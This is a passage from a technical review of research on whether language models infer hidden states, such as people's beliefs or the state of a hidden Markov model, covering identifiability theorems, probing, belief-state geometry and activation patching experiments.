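Better data can help separate beliefs from desires. If the teapot is in plain view on the left, people almost certainly believe it is there, so their steps reveal what they want. If their tastes don't change, their steps on other days then reveal what they believe. Stories and news reports often provide similar information by describing what a person could see. People also write that they would love a cup of tea, but saying so is another act that depends on beliefs and desires, including the desire to be polite.

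### Any goal fits any behaviour

The teapot test assumes that people walk towards what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without such an assumption. They represent a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, which gives an action for every situation. The person's goals are a reward function $R$, which assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ turns goals into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the person's rationality and irrationality, including mistakes caused by false beliefs.

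An observer sees only an agent's policy, $\pi$. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

The usual remedy in statistics is to prefer simpler explanations, which here means pairs of planner and reward that a shorter computer program can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. Any pair that fits must contain at least about as much information as the policy $\pi$, because one can compute $\pi$ from it. But some absurd pairs contain hardly any more. In one, the person has no goals and just follows $\pi$. In another, the person's only goal at each moment is to do what $\pi$ prescribes.

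If the pair $(p, R)$ fits a person's behavior, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that acts on the negative of whatever reward it is given. Flipping the signs adds only a few characters to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants tea and is good at getting it from one who hates tea and is very bad at avoiding it.

They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to give the right answer the shortest description.

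Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly and so can already predict every action. A language model could therefore predict actions perfectly without choosing the right explanation for them.

Choosing between explanations that fit the behavior equally well requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about goals or rationality that nobody can deduce from observation. A common one is that people choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$, so that better actions are more likely. This excludes the backwards planner, but it treats systematic mistakes as preferences. Other methods assume particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Researchers have also tried to learn how people plan from examples with known goals, but somebody has to supply those goals.

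People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Language models can get around the theorem by learning these assumptions from text. Text is full of remarks such as "she went left because she thought the tea was there", and a model that learns to predict them can pick up the assumptions behind them. The model learns how people attribute beliefs and desires, including the errors they make. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to build on the judgements that people share, but they also point out that judgements of behaviour vary between cultures, and that people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions in a survey. Any explanation of a person's behaviour therefore depends on choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

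### When activations approximate the posterior

There are positive results too. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove that, under certain assumptions, activations approximate a linear function of the log posterior over hidden concepts. In their model, a set of concepts $c$ generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

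The concepts might be topic, sentiment or a speaker's intent. A language model computes a vector of activations $f(x)$ in its last layer, and has a learned vector $g(y)$ for each token. It makes $p(y \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}$. The theorem is that

$$f(x) \approx A \begin{pmatrix} \log p(c_1 \mid x) \\ \log p(c_2 \mid x) \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} + b,$$

where $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are all the possible combinations of concepts, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for every text. This would explain why simple linear probes work as often as they do.

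The proof compares tokens $y_j$ with a reference token $y_0$. For a perfect predictor, $f(x) \cdot (g(y_j) - g(y_0))$ equals the log-odds of $y_j$ against $y_0$. Bayes' rule turns these log-odds into a weighted sum of the $\log p(c_i \mid x)$, with weights $p(c_i \mid y_j) - p(c_i \mid y_0)$, plus a constant and a remainder. Repeating this for as many tokens as $f(x)$ has dimensions gives enough equations to solve for $f(x)$. Most of the assumptions keep the remainder small.

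| Assumption | Do human beliefs meet it? |
|---|---|
| The network predicts the next token perfectly. | No real network does, and rare effects of a belief are easy to miss. |
| Concepts take a finite number of separate values. | Roughly, if one rounds off degrees of confidence. |
| Given the concepts, the next token doesn't depend on the earlier words. | Only if the concepts also include grammar, topic and the last few words. |
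| Enough tokens have vectors $g(y)$ that differ in independent directions. | This concerns the network alone, and random initialisation makes it almost certain. |
| The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. | Often for opinions that a writer states openly, rarely for private ones. |
| For the tokens in the proof, swapping one for another barely changes the odds of the concepts. | Doubtful for any word that gives a belief away. |

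The most serious obstacle is that Liu and colleagues' approximation requires near-certainty about the concepts. They allow for concepts that never show in a sentence, such as a speaker's intent. But the approximation holds only as $\epsilon$, the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong given the context and the next token, approaches zero. The poker reader who gave 77% to a high card was much less certain than this requires.

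The condition on tokens has two parts. The distributions $p(c \mid y_j)$ and $p(c \mid y_0)$ must be very close, with a distance that shrinks faster than $1/|\log \epsilon|$. The log posteriors after the context and either token must also differ by no more than a small $\delta$ that approaches zero. By contrast, a single move in one of the games from Sobotka and colleagues multiplied the odds of an opponent's type by 2.25. Informative tokens like this are the ones from which a network would learn about a hidden state. The proof can leave them out, but for a large model it needs thousands of tokens that meet the condition.

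The differences that must be tiny are also the weights that carry information about the concepts into $f(x)$. Making them smaller shrinks both the signal and the remainder, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the signal stays larger than the remainder.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the closeness condition is hard to verify, but they tested some of the theorem's consequences. In simulations with known concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more visible variables, as the theory predicts. For the Llama 2 and Pythia models, they used 27 sets of word pairs, with the words in each pair differing in a single two-valued concept. The direction between the paired words lined up with the linear classifier for that concept and much less with the others. This is reasonable evidence for concepts that show in the wording, but it doesn't extend to private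 beliefs. The theorem also covers only the last layer, while other studies often find concepts in the middle layers.

A follow-up paper, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), aims to recover each concept separately. Its theorem describes activations as a linear mixture of $\log p(z_k \mid x)$ for individual concepts $z_k$, and the method tries to undo the mixture without labels. This approach requires the context alone to determine the concepts almost completely, leaving close to zero entropy. The poker example does not meet this condition, because the reader still has 0.78 bits of uncertainty, out of a maximum of one bit, about whether the card is high or low.

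Undoing the mixture also has no unique solution, especially when the concepts outnumber the activations' dimensions. *Concept Component Analysis* therefore assumes that only a few concepts are active in any one text. The researchers tried 12 versions of the method and report advantages over sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into features, including in a test on 113 datasets. The method may well be a better tool for interpreting models, but its guarantee about hidden states covers only those that a careful reader could already work out from the text.

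### What truthful speakers give away

Theorems about meaning also depend on assumptions, in this case about speakers. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) addresses the dispute over whether unit tests could teach a model what code does. The learner in the paper can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, as a test in a program might assert. It has to represent expressions so that it can tell, in any context, which ones are equal.

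A learner can give expressions with equal values the same representation if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string with the same value, so "2+6" and "4+4" get the same representation.

Inferring values from text can become impossible when they depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programs that check whether a number $n$ is less than a secret number $m$, which may be infinite. If the check comes out true for every value of $n$ up to 1,000, $m$ could be infinite or it could be 1,001. After any finite number of true results, the learner still cannot tell whether $m$ is infinite.

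The proof is sound, but its standard is extremely demanding because the learner must make no mistakes in infinitely many contexts. If $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can quickly find the relevant value of $m$ by repeatedly halving the range. Running the programs any finite number of times would leave the same doubt, so the obstacle in this example is finite evidence rather than a lack of contact with the world. The researchers state that they prove nothing about natural languages.

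Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, treat the speaker's beliefs as a hidden variable, as Andreas does, so a language model sees only an average over all speakers. By assuming more about speakers, they show that this average can reveal which sentences entail which others.

In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. A sentence $x$ then entails $y$ exactly when

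$$p(xy) = p(xx),$$

that is, when a speaker is as likely to say $x$ and then $y$ as to say $x$ twice. The reason is that everyone who believes $x$ also believes $y$.

For example, suppose that speakers are equally likely to think John has zero, one, two or three cats. They can say "John has a cat", say "John has at least two cats", or stop. The chance of "at least two cats" followed by "a cat" is 5.6%, the same as the chance of "at least two cats" twice, so the test correctly shows that "at least two cats" entails "a cat". It shows no entailment in the other direction, because the chance of "a cat" followed by "at least two cats" is 5.6%, but the chance of "a cat" twice is 11.8%.

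Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. A more realistic version, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, assumes that they weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of saying it. The test becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. This version assumes that listeners take in everything the first time, while real speakers often repeat themselves to make sure.

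The 2021 and 2022 results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In the 2021 result, the learner gets a finite number of yes-or-no answers and no account of why speakers say what they say. In the 2022 result, the ideal model has the exact probability of every text, and whoever applies the test knows how speakers choose their words.

Exact probabilities are hard to obtain. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences for entailment by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$, or ten million times as many. A language model could in principle estimate the probabilities that counting misses, but the test relies on the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that training does little to make a network's estimate of it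 accurate. Still, in an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, a simple model based on three-word sequences separated entailments from non-entailments better than chance.

The assumption of truthfulness also matters a lot. It requires only that speakers believe what they say, so honest mistakes don't violate it. But if all speakers chose at random among sentences they believed to be false, the first test would reverse every entailment. Anyone who thinks "John has a cat" is false also thinks "John has at least two cats" is false, so the test would wrongly indicate that having a cat entails having at least two.

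No amount of text can distinguish a community of truthful speakers from a community of consistent liars in whose language every sentence means the opposite, because both would write exactly the same texts. It is safe to assume that people are sincere in most everyday writing, but this assumption is weakest for writers who have something to gain by misleading their readers.

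## Networks trained on sequences with a known hidden state

Researchers can train networks on artificial languages whose rules they wrote themselves. They then know the hidden state behind every symbol and can calculate the exact posterior, meaning what an ideal reader would infer about the hidden state from any text in that language. Nobody can do this for a Reddit comment, because nobody knows the process that produced it.

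Most of these languages come from hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emit a visible symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a process called Zero-One-Random. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats, so a sample might be 010011011. Its three hidden states are $S_0$ (about to emit the 0), $S_1$ (about to emit the 1) and $S_R$ (about to emit the random bit). A reader who starts partway through has to work out which state the process is in.

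### Updating the posterior by hand

Let $\eta$ be the reader's current posterior, written as a row of probabilities with one entry per hidden state. After the reader sees a symbol $x$, the new posterior is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Since $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. This sum is the probability the reader gave to $x$ before seeing it, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The update is Bayes' rule for a state that can change at every step.

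With the states in the order $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$, the matrices for Zero-One-Random are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reader starts with $\eta = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and sees a 1. Then $\eta T^{(1)} = (\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13)$, whose entries sum to $\tfrac12$, so the new posterior is $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$. The 1 was probably the fixed bit, in which case the random bit comes next.

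If another 1 follows, $\eta T^{(1)} = (\tfrac13, 0, 0)$, and dividing by $\tfrac13$ gives $(1, 0, 0)$. Only a fixed 1 followed by a random 1 can produce 11, so the reader is now certain of the state. If a 0 follows instead, $\eta T^{(0)} = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0)$, and the posterior is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$.

| Text so far | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
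| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

After 10, 01 or no text at all, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the odds for the symbol after that differ. A network trained only to predict the next symbol might or might not distinguish the three cases.

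### A fractal in the activations

The main experiment by Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state 85% of the time and each of the other symbols 7.5% of the time.

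The reader of a Mess3 text never becomes certain of the hidden state. After one A, there is an 85% chance that the process is in the state matching A, and a second A raises this to 97%. If a B follows the first A instead, the probabilities of the states matching A, B and C are 36%, 59% and 5%. The three probabilities together are called the posterior. Since they always add up to 1, each posterior can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Plotting the posteriors for all possible texts produces a fractal, because each new symbol maps the whole figure onto a smaller, bent copy of itself near one corner.

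Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next Mess3 symbol in texts of up to ten symbols. They recorded the 64 activations at the end of the last layer for every possible text and used linear regression to map them to the true posterior. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce an impressive picture by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the error hardly changed. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which text belonged to which point, the regression mapped every text to the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually.

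These controls are good, but Mess3 is an easy case in one respect, because any network that predicts it well must have the probabilities of the hidden states available at its output. If $p$ is the probability that the process is in the state matching A, then the chance that the next symbol is A is about $0.11 + 0.66p$. The same holds for B and C, so the correct predictions form a smaller copy of the same fractal. A linear map from activations to the state probabilities is less trivial, because a transformer's final step turns activations into predictions through an exponential function. But tests on Mess3 can't show whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol.

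### Distinctions that the next symbol doesn't need

A second process, Random-Random-XOR, is a better test of this. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states, and reading its output can lead to 36 different posteriors over those states. Many of them give the same odds for the next symbol. For example, a reader who knows that the first random bit has just appeared should give even odds for the next bit whether the first was 0 or 1, but will need the first bit to predict the third.

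Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of posteriors with the distances between the corresponding activations. The two matched closely, with $R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit. Distances between next-symbol predictions matched the activations much less well, with $R^2 = 0.31$, so the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. The pattern didn't appear in any single layer, only in the combined activations from all the layers.

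The network keeps such distinctions because training penalises errors at every position, and the computation at later positions uses activations from earlier ones. Information that doesn't help predict the next symbol may be needed two symbols later. The last layer is an exception because later positions never use its output. That output only has to support one prediction, so the network can drop any distinction the prediction doesn't need. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers say this is probably why some posteriors are missing from the last layer.

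A network can also drop a distinction if attention can recover it later from the text, as in the earlier example of the three coins. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a language of only two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can have the same last-layer output after A as after B.

This example concerns only the last layer. Even across all its layers, a perfect predictor need not hold everything relevant to the future at each position, although Shai and colleagues suggest it must. Suppose the texts are ACCA and BCCB. At the first C, no layer needs any trace of the first letter, because the network can still look back at that letter when it reaches the second C. So training produced the Random-Random-XOR result even though perfect prediction alone didn't require it.

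### How attention changes the calculation

The update rule computes each posterior from the previous posterior and the current symbol. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, instead adds up contributions from each earlier symbol, using positive weights. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention can compute under this constraint and compared the result with one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3.

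If $s_d$ is the hidden state after $d$ symbols, attention can compute

$$P(s_d) + \sum_{t=1}^{d} \big[P(s_d \mid x_t) - P(s_d)\big].$$

This calculation starts from the probabilities before any reading and adds a separate correction for each symbol $x_t$, as though it were the only one the reader had seen. Corrections for earlier symbols are smaller, because the process may have changed state since. If $m$ is the chance of moving to each of the other states, each step back multiplies the correction by $1 - 3m$.

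The sum is an approximation. In a version with $m = 0.15$, where the matching symbol appears 60% of the time, the formula gives a 75% chance of the matching state after two As in a row, and the true figure is 73%. After ten As, the formula gives 92% and the true figure is 82%. The formula overestimates because adding the corrections ignores how much the evidence from the symbols overlaps.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this approximate figure, also a fractal, in the activations just after attention. The attention weights fell with distance at nearly the predicted rate. The other part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then transformed the figure into a close approximation of the true posterior.

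The theory also predicted that a transformer with a single attention head would fail when $m$ is above 1/3. The factor $1 - 3m$ is then negative, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. With $m = 0.5$, for example, the process is never in the same state twice in a row. A head is one set of attention weights, which can't be negative, so the single-head transformer learned a distorted version of the triangle and predicted worse. With two heads, one could handle the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and ordinary training was enough for the network to learn the correct triangle.

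In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found that small transformers can carry out such updates very accurately even when the process is new. They generated a new hidden Markov model with five states for every sequence, so the network couldn't memorise the answers. On average, its predictions were within 0.0002 bits of the exact ones. However, each sequence began with a description of the hidden Markov model's probabilities, so the network didn't have to infer them.

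### Decoding without learning

A probe might recover the posterior from activations even if training contributed nothing. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this with two-layer transformers and processes with four hidden states. A linear probe recovered the posterior with an $R^2$ of 0.93 when the visible symbols revealed the state clearly, 0.85 when they revealed it moderately and 0.78 when they barely revealed it. But the probe did nearly as well on an untrained transformer of the same design, and as well or better on a record of the last four symbols. An untrained network transforms its input but preserves the information in it, so the probe can compute much of the posterior itself.

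This is a useful warning, but the trained networks had only a short training run. With 1,200 training sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, each network received no more than about 150 updates. Shai and colleagues trained their transformer on Mess3 for far longer, and it matched the posterior more closely as training went on.

The same study also intervened on the network's activations, which the 2024 experiments did not do. It sorted the activations into four clusters, roughly one per hidden state, and replaced those in one text with those from another. When symbols clearly revealed the hidden state, a replacement from a different cluster changed the network's predictions 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. The ratio was 11 with moderately revealing symbols and 3 with barely revealing ones, where both changes were tiny. This is some evidence that the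 network uses what the clusters capture, but replacing all the activations at a position also replaces everything else they contain, including traces of the latest symbol.

### Training for the posterior directly

Changing the training task is one way to avoid relying on luck. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a small helper network to ordinary training. The helper receives the last-layer activations at one position and the actual next token, and has to predict the last-layer activations at the following position.

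They prove that if the model does both tasks perfectly, its last-layer activations contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. One can compute the probability of each next token from the activations, then compute the activations that would follow that token, and repeat. In the language with ACA and BCB, the activations after A and after B now have to differ, because the same next token, C, must lead to different activations in each case.

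The researchers tested the method on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. The starting point and the turns determine where the taxi is, so this tests whether a network summarises the past compactly rather than whether it tracks uncertainty. The models trained the ordinary way and with the new method both produced legal next turns every time. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the ordinary model continued them identically 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the new method. The new method reduced the number of dimensions the activations occupied from 160 to about 53. When random detours replaced three quarters of the models' choices, 95% of trips were valid with the new method and 85% with ordinary training.

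But training a model to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% on the detours and about 58 dimensions, even though that method has no comparable guarantee. The benefit in ordinary language was small. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a compact summary of the past, but it's unclear how much a language model loses without one.

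### From three states to a person

Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A posterior over three states needs only two numbers, but a posterior over all the possible hidden states behind a web page would need far more numbers than a network has activations, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one form of compression by running five small processes at once and combining their outputs into one of 432 symbols. Tracking the processes separately takes two numbers each, or ten in total, while tracking every combination takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$. The trained transformer used about ten dimensions, even though a larger version had room for all 242 and nothing in the data marked the symbols as combinations.

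Tracking each process separately loses no information as long as the text doesn't create links between the processes. The researchers then created such links by replacing some symbols with random ones. Networks still learned the compact, separate representation first. With little noise they stayed close to it, and with more noise they slowly added dimensions.

This habit could make it harder to infer what people think. In the earlier tea example, seeing someone walk left reveals only which desire goes with which belief. A network that tracked desires and beliefs separately would lose this link.

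The 2024 experiments also used stationary processes, whose rules never change, and every text came from the same process. Real text comes from many authors. Shai and colleagues compare different users to separate processes, so a reader has to infer both which process is running and what state it is in. Andreas's toy encyclopedia covers part of this, but its authors' types stay fixed throughout an article.

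The hidden states in these experiments are also not beliefs. A Mess3 state isn't about anything and can't be wrong, unlike Pat's expectation about the bowling ball. A hidden Markov model could include an agent like Pat, for example with states that specify both where an object is and where the agent thinks it is. But Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the posterior for the smallest process that produces the text, and for a person's writing, that process may have no separate part for what the person believes.

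## Hidden-state tracking in pretrained language models

A network trained on the artificial languages has little to do except track the hidden state. A model of English also has to handle spelling, grammar, facts and topic, so training might not lead it to devote capacity to a hidden variable that barely affects the words. This is hard to test because the true posterior over hidden states is unknown for ordinary text.

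### Planting a variable in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around this by adding a new hidden variable to text written by a language model. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, it has a 95% chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so it spends about 20 tokens in each state.

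The writer, called the teacher, was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Each state of the variable corresponded to a direction in the teacher's activations. While the variable was in a given state, Jerpelea added that state's direction to the teacher's residual stream. This technique, known as steering, slightly changed the words the teacher produced.

The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

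$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

For any one token, nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero, so the autoencoder describes the token's activations with only a few directions, called features. From a dictionary of about 16,000 features, Jerpelea picked eight that were nearly perpendicular, were not active together in natural text, and changed the teacher's word choices when added. Their meanings didn't matter, but Jerpelea preferred features that a reader would find hard to spot. These eight features don't form a ring in English, so a network that learns the ring must have learned it from the planted variable.

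The resulting text looks roughly normal. One sample describes a game that "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim". The teacher generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, and Jerpelea trained a second transformer, the student, from scratch on this text. The student has 110 million parameters and received no information about the states, the directions or the teacher's activations. It is not a pretrained model in the usual sense, but it had to learn both English and the hidden variable from the same text.

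### What an ideal reader could infer

The ideal reader in this experiment knows how the variable moves and can run the teacher with each of the eight directions. If $b_{t-1}(i)$ is the probability of state $i$ before the token $x_t$ appears, the new posterior is

$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, P_j(x_t \mid x_1 \cdots x_{t-1}),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and $P_j$ is the teacher's probability for the token when steered towards state $j$. This is the same update as in the artificial languages, except that a language model supplies the probability of each symbol.

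Suppose the reader is certain that the variable is in state 3, and the next token is "game". The teacher would write "game" with probability 1%, 2% and 8% when steered towards states 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The variable had a 95% chance of staying in state 3 and a 2.5% chance of moving to each neighbour. Multiplying these probabilities and rescaling gives 1.2% for state 2, 89.4% for state 3 and 9.4% for state 4. Although "game" is four times as likely in state 4 as in state 3, one such word is not enough to outweigh the variable's strong tendency to stay in the same state.

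The calculation is exact because each new token depended only on the visible text and the current state. When generating text, a transformer normally reuses its stored computations for earlier tokens, which would have contained traces of earlier steering. At every token, Jerpelea therefore rebuilt these computations without steering.

Jerpelea then fitted a linear probe to the student's activations on 4,000 new documents and tested it on 1,000 more. At the best layer, the probe recovered the ideal reader's posterior with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's top-ranked state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for random guessing.

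That is a good result given how little evidence each token supplies, about 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits). Identifying one of eight states takes 3 bits, which would require 21 to 42 tokens even if their evidence never overlapped, and the variable has usually changed by then.

### Recognising the states and knowing the ring

Jerpelea also trained two control students. The first learned from text the teacher wrote without steering. A probe of its activations recovered little of the posterior, although it still predicted the state better than chance, because the eight directions are features of ordinary English. This student had also learned English, and its probe was trained on the same labels, so the probe alone cannot account for the posterior recovered from the main student.

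The second control student learned from text with the same eight states and the same 95% chance of staying, but the variable could jump from any state to any other. On the ring documents, a probe of this student reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and identified the right state 52% of the time. Most of the success in the main experiment was therefore possible without knowing the ring, by recognising how each direction affects the words and combining that evidence over a stretch of text.

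Knowing which states are neighbours on the ring should help most just after a move, when it leaves two candidates for the new state instead of seven. Jerpelea checked this by testing only the part of each document before the variable's first move. The main student and the second control student did equally well there, as expected if the 0.08 difference in $R^2$ came from this knowledge.

The student's activations provide more direct evidence of the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, and in layers 9 to 11 the eight averages formed a circle in the right order. But the circle could have come from traces of the previous state. Just after a move from state 2 to state 3, for example, the activations may still reflect state 2, which would pull the average for state 3 towards the average for state 2. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first move, the circle disappeared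 from the two main dimensions.

It was still detectable elsewhere, where a circle with the states in the right order accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control students, the right order did not stand out from the others. The main student had apparently learned both how to recognise the states and how they follow one another.

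Jerpelea didn't intervene on the activations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the student uses the posterior. It also used only one ring and one teacher. The planted variable is easier to learn than most human beliefs would be, because it nudges every word in the corpus in one of eight fixed ways.

### New processes in the prompt

Researchers can also test a model pretrained on natural text by putting the output of an artificial process in its prompt. The model has to work out both the process's rules and its current state from the prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 samples from a normal distribution and found that the model's activations encoded estimates of the distribution's parameters along curved surfaces.

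Balcells and colleagues (2026) used hidden Markov models in *Large language models develop belief state geometry in-context*. Their method is described in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who reused their code. The model reads 20,000 tokens from one of six processes. The researchers then use linear probes to try to recover the posterior over the hidden states from every layer, and steer the activations along the directions the probes found. According to Li and colleagues, Balcells and colleagues found the posterior's geometry in openly available models, along with evidence that the models use it. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three pairs of models from Alibaba's Qwen family and measured peak $R^2$ values between 0.85 and 0.99 for the posterior, within the range Balcells and colleagues had reported for six models.

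The models also kept information in the posterior that doesn't affect the prediction of the next symbol, such as the difference between being sure a coin is fair and thinking it equally likely to be either of two coins with equal and opposite biases. When a hidden state changes slowly, neighbouring tokens have nearly the same posterior, so a probe trained on some tokens will do well on those in between without having learned much. Li and colleagues therefore trained the probes for this information on some sequences and tested them on a different one.

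### Near-ideal predictions without a posterior

A model can predict almost as well as the ideal reader without doing the same computation. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models. The hidden Markov models all had four hidden states but differed in how predictably the state changed, how clearly the symbols revealed it, and the number of symbols (two, four or eight).

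As the prompt grew towards 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal reader who knew the rules, though in some cases they didn't. Dai and colleagues then compared the predictions with those of standard algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | estimates the rules of the process |
| Spectral | uses the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples to keep a running summary |
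| Linear n-gram | adds up a contribution from each of the last $n$ symbols |
| Nonlinear n-gram | takes account of combinations of the last $n$ symbols |

No algorithm matched the language models in every setting and at every prompt length. Dai and colleagues could rule out only Baum–Welch, because it was already accurate after short prompts, while the language models improved gradually.

They also trained a small transformer on a single process with three hidden states. One layer with one attention head was enough, and the attention fell mostly on recent symbols. The network's output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols, and extending the window beyond about six symbols made little difference. Such a network can compute each prediction afresh from the last few symbols, without having to update a posterior from one symbol to the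 next.

A short window often works well because old evidence becomes less informative about the current hidden state. In one of the settings where the state changes quickly, the information a symbol gives about the current state roughly halves at every step, so only 0.4% is left after eight steps. In one of the slow settings, it shrinks by about 10% per step and 43% is left after eight, so a short window misses useful evidence. Dai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models still rely on something like a window in slow settings, even though a longer memory would improve their predictions.

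Probes have trouble distinguishing a model that tracks the posterior over hidden states from one that only keeps a record of recent symbols, because they can approximate the posterior from that record. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe with access to enough dimensions could decode the posterior almost perfectly from the second layer on. The activations also showed a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues found, but the fractal doesn't establish how the model makes its predictions.

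Dai and colleagues therefore used activation patching on pairs of texts that implied different hidden states, replacing the activations at the last position of one text with those from the other. In later layers, this changed the model's prediction to suit the other text. In the slow, noisy setting, replacing every activation at that position in the first three layers didn't have this effect, even though the posterior was already decodable there. Later layers could still get the information they needed from earlier positions, which were left unchanged, so the model did not rely on what was decodable at the last position in the early layers.

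The replacements also helped compare algorithms. A forecast based only on the latest symbol was easy to decode from Qwen3-1.7B in both a fast and a slow setting. Replacing it changed the model's predictions in the fast setting and had almost no effect in the slow one. Replacing a forecast based on a window of recent symbols changed the predictions in both. But such a forecast is closely related to the ideal posterior, so changing one will usually change the other. A sharper test would use pairs of texts that end in the same eight symbols but whose beginnings imply different hidden states. A model that used only a short window would make the same predictions for both texts.

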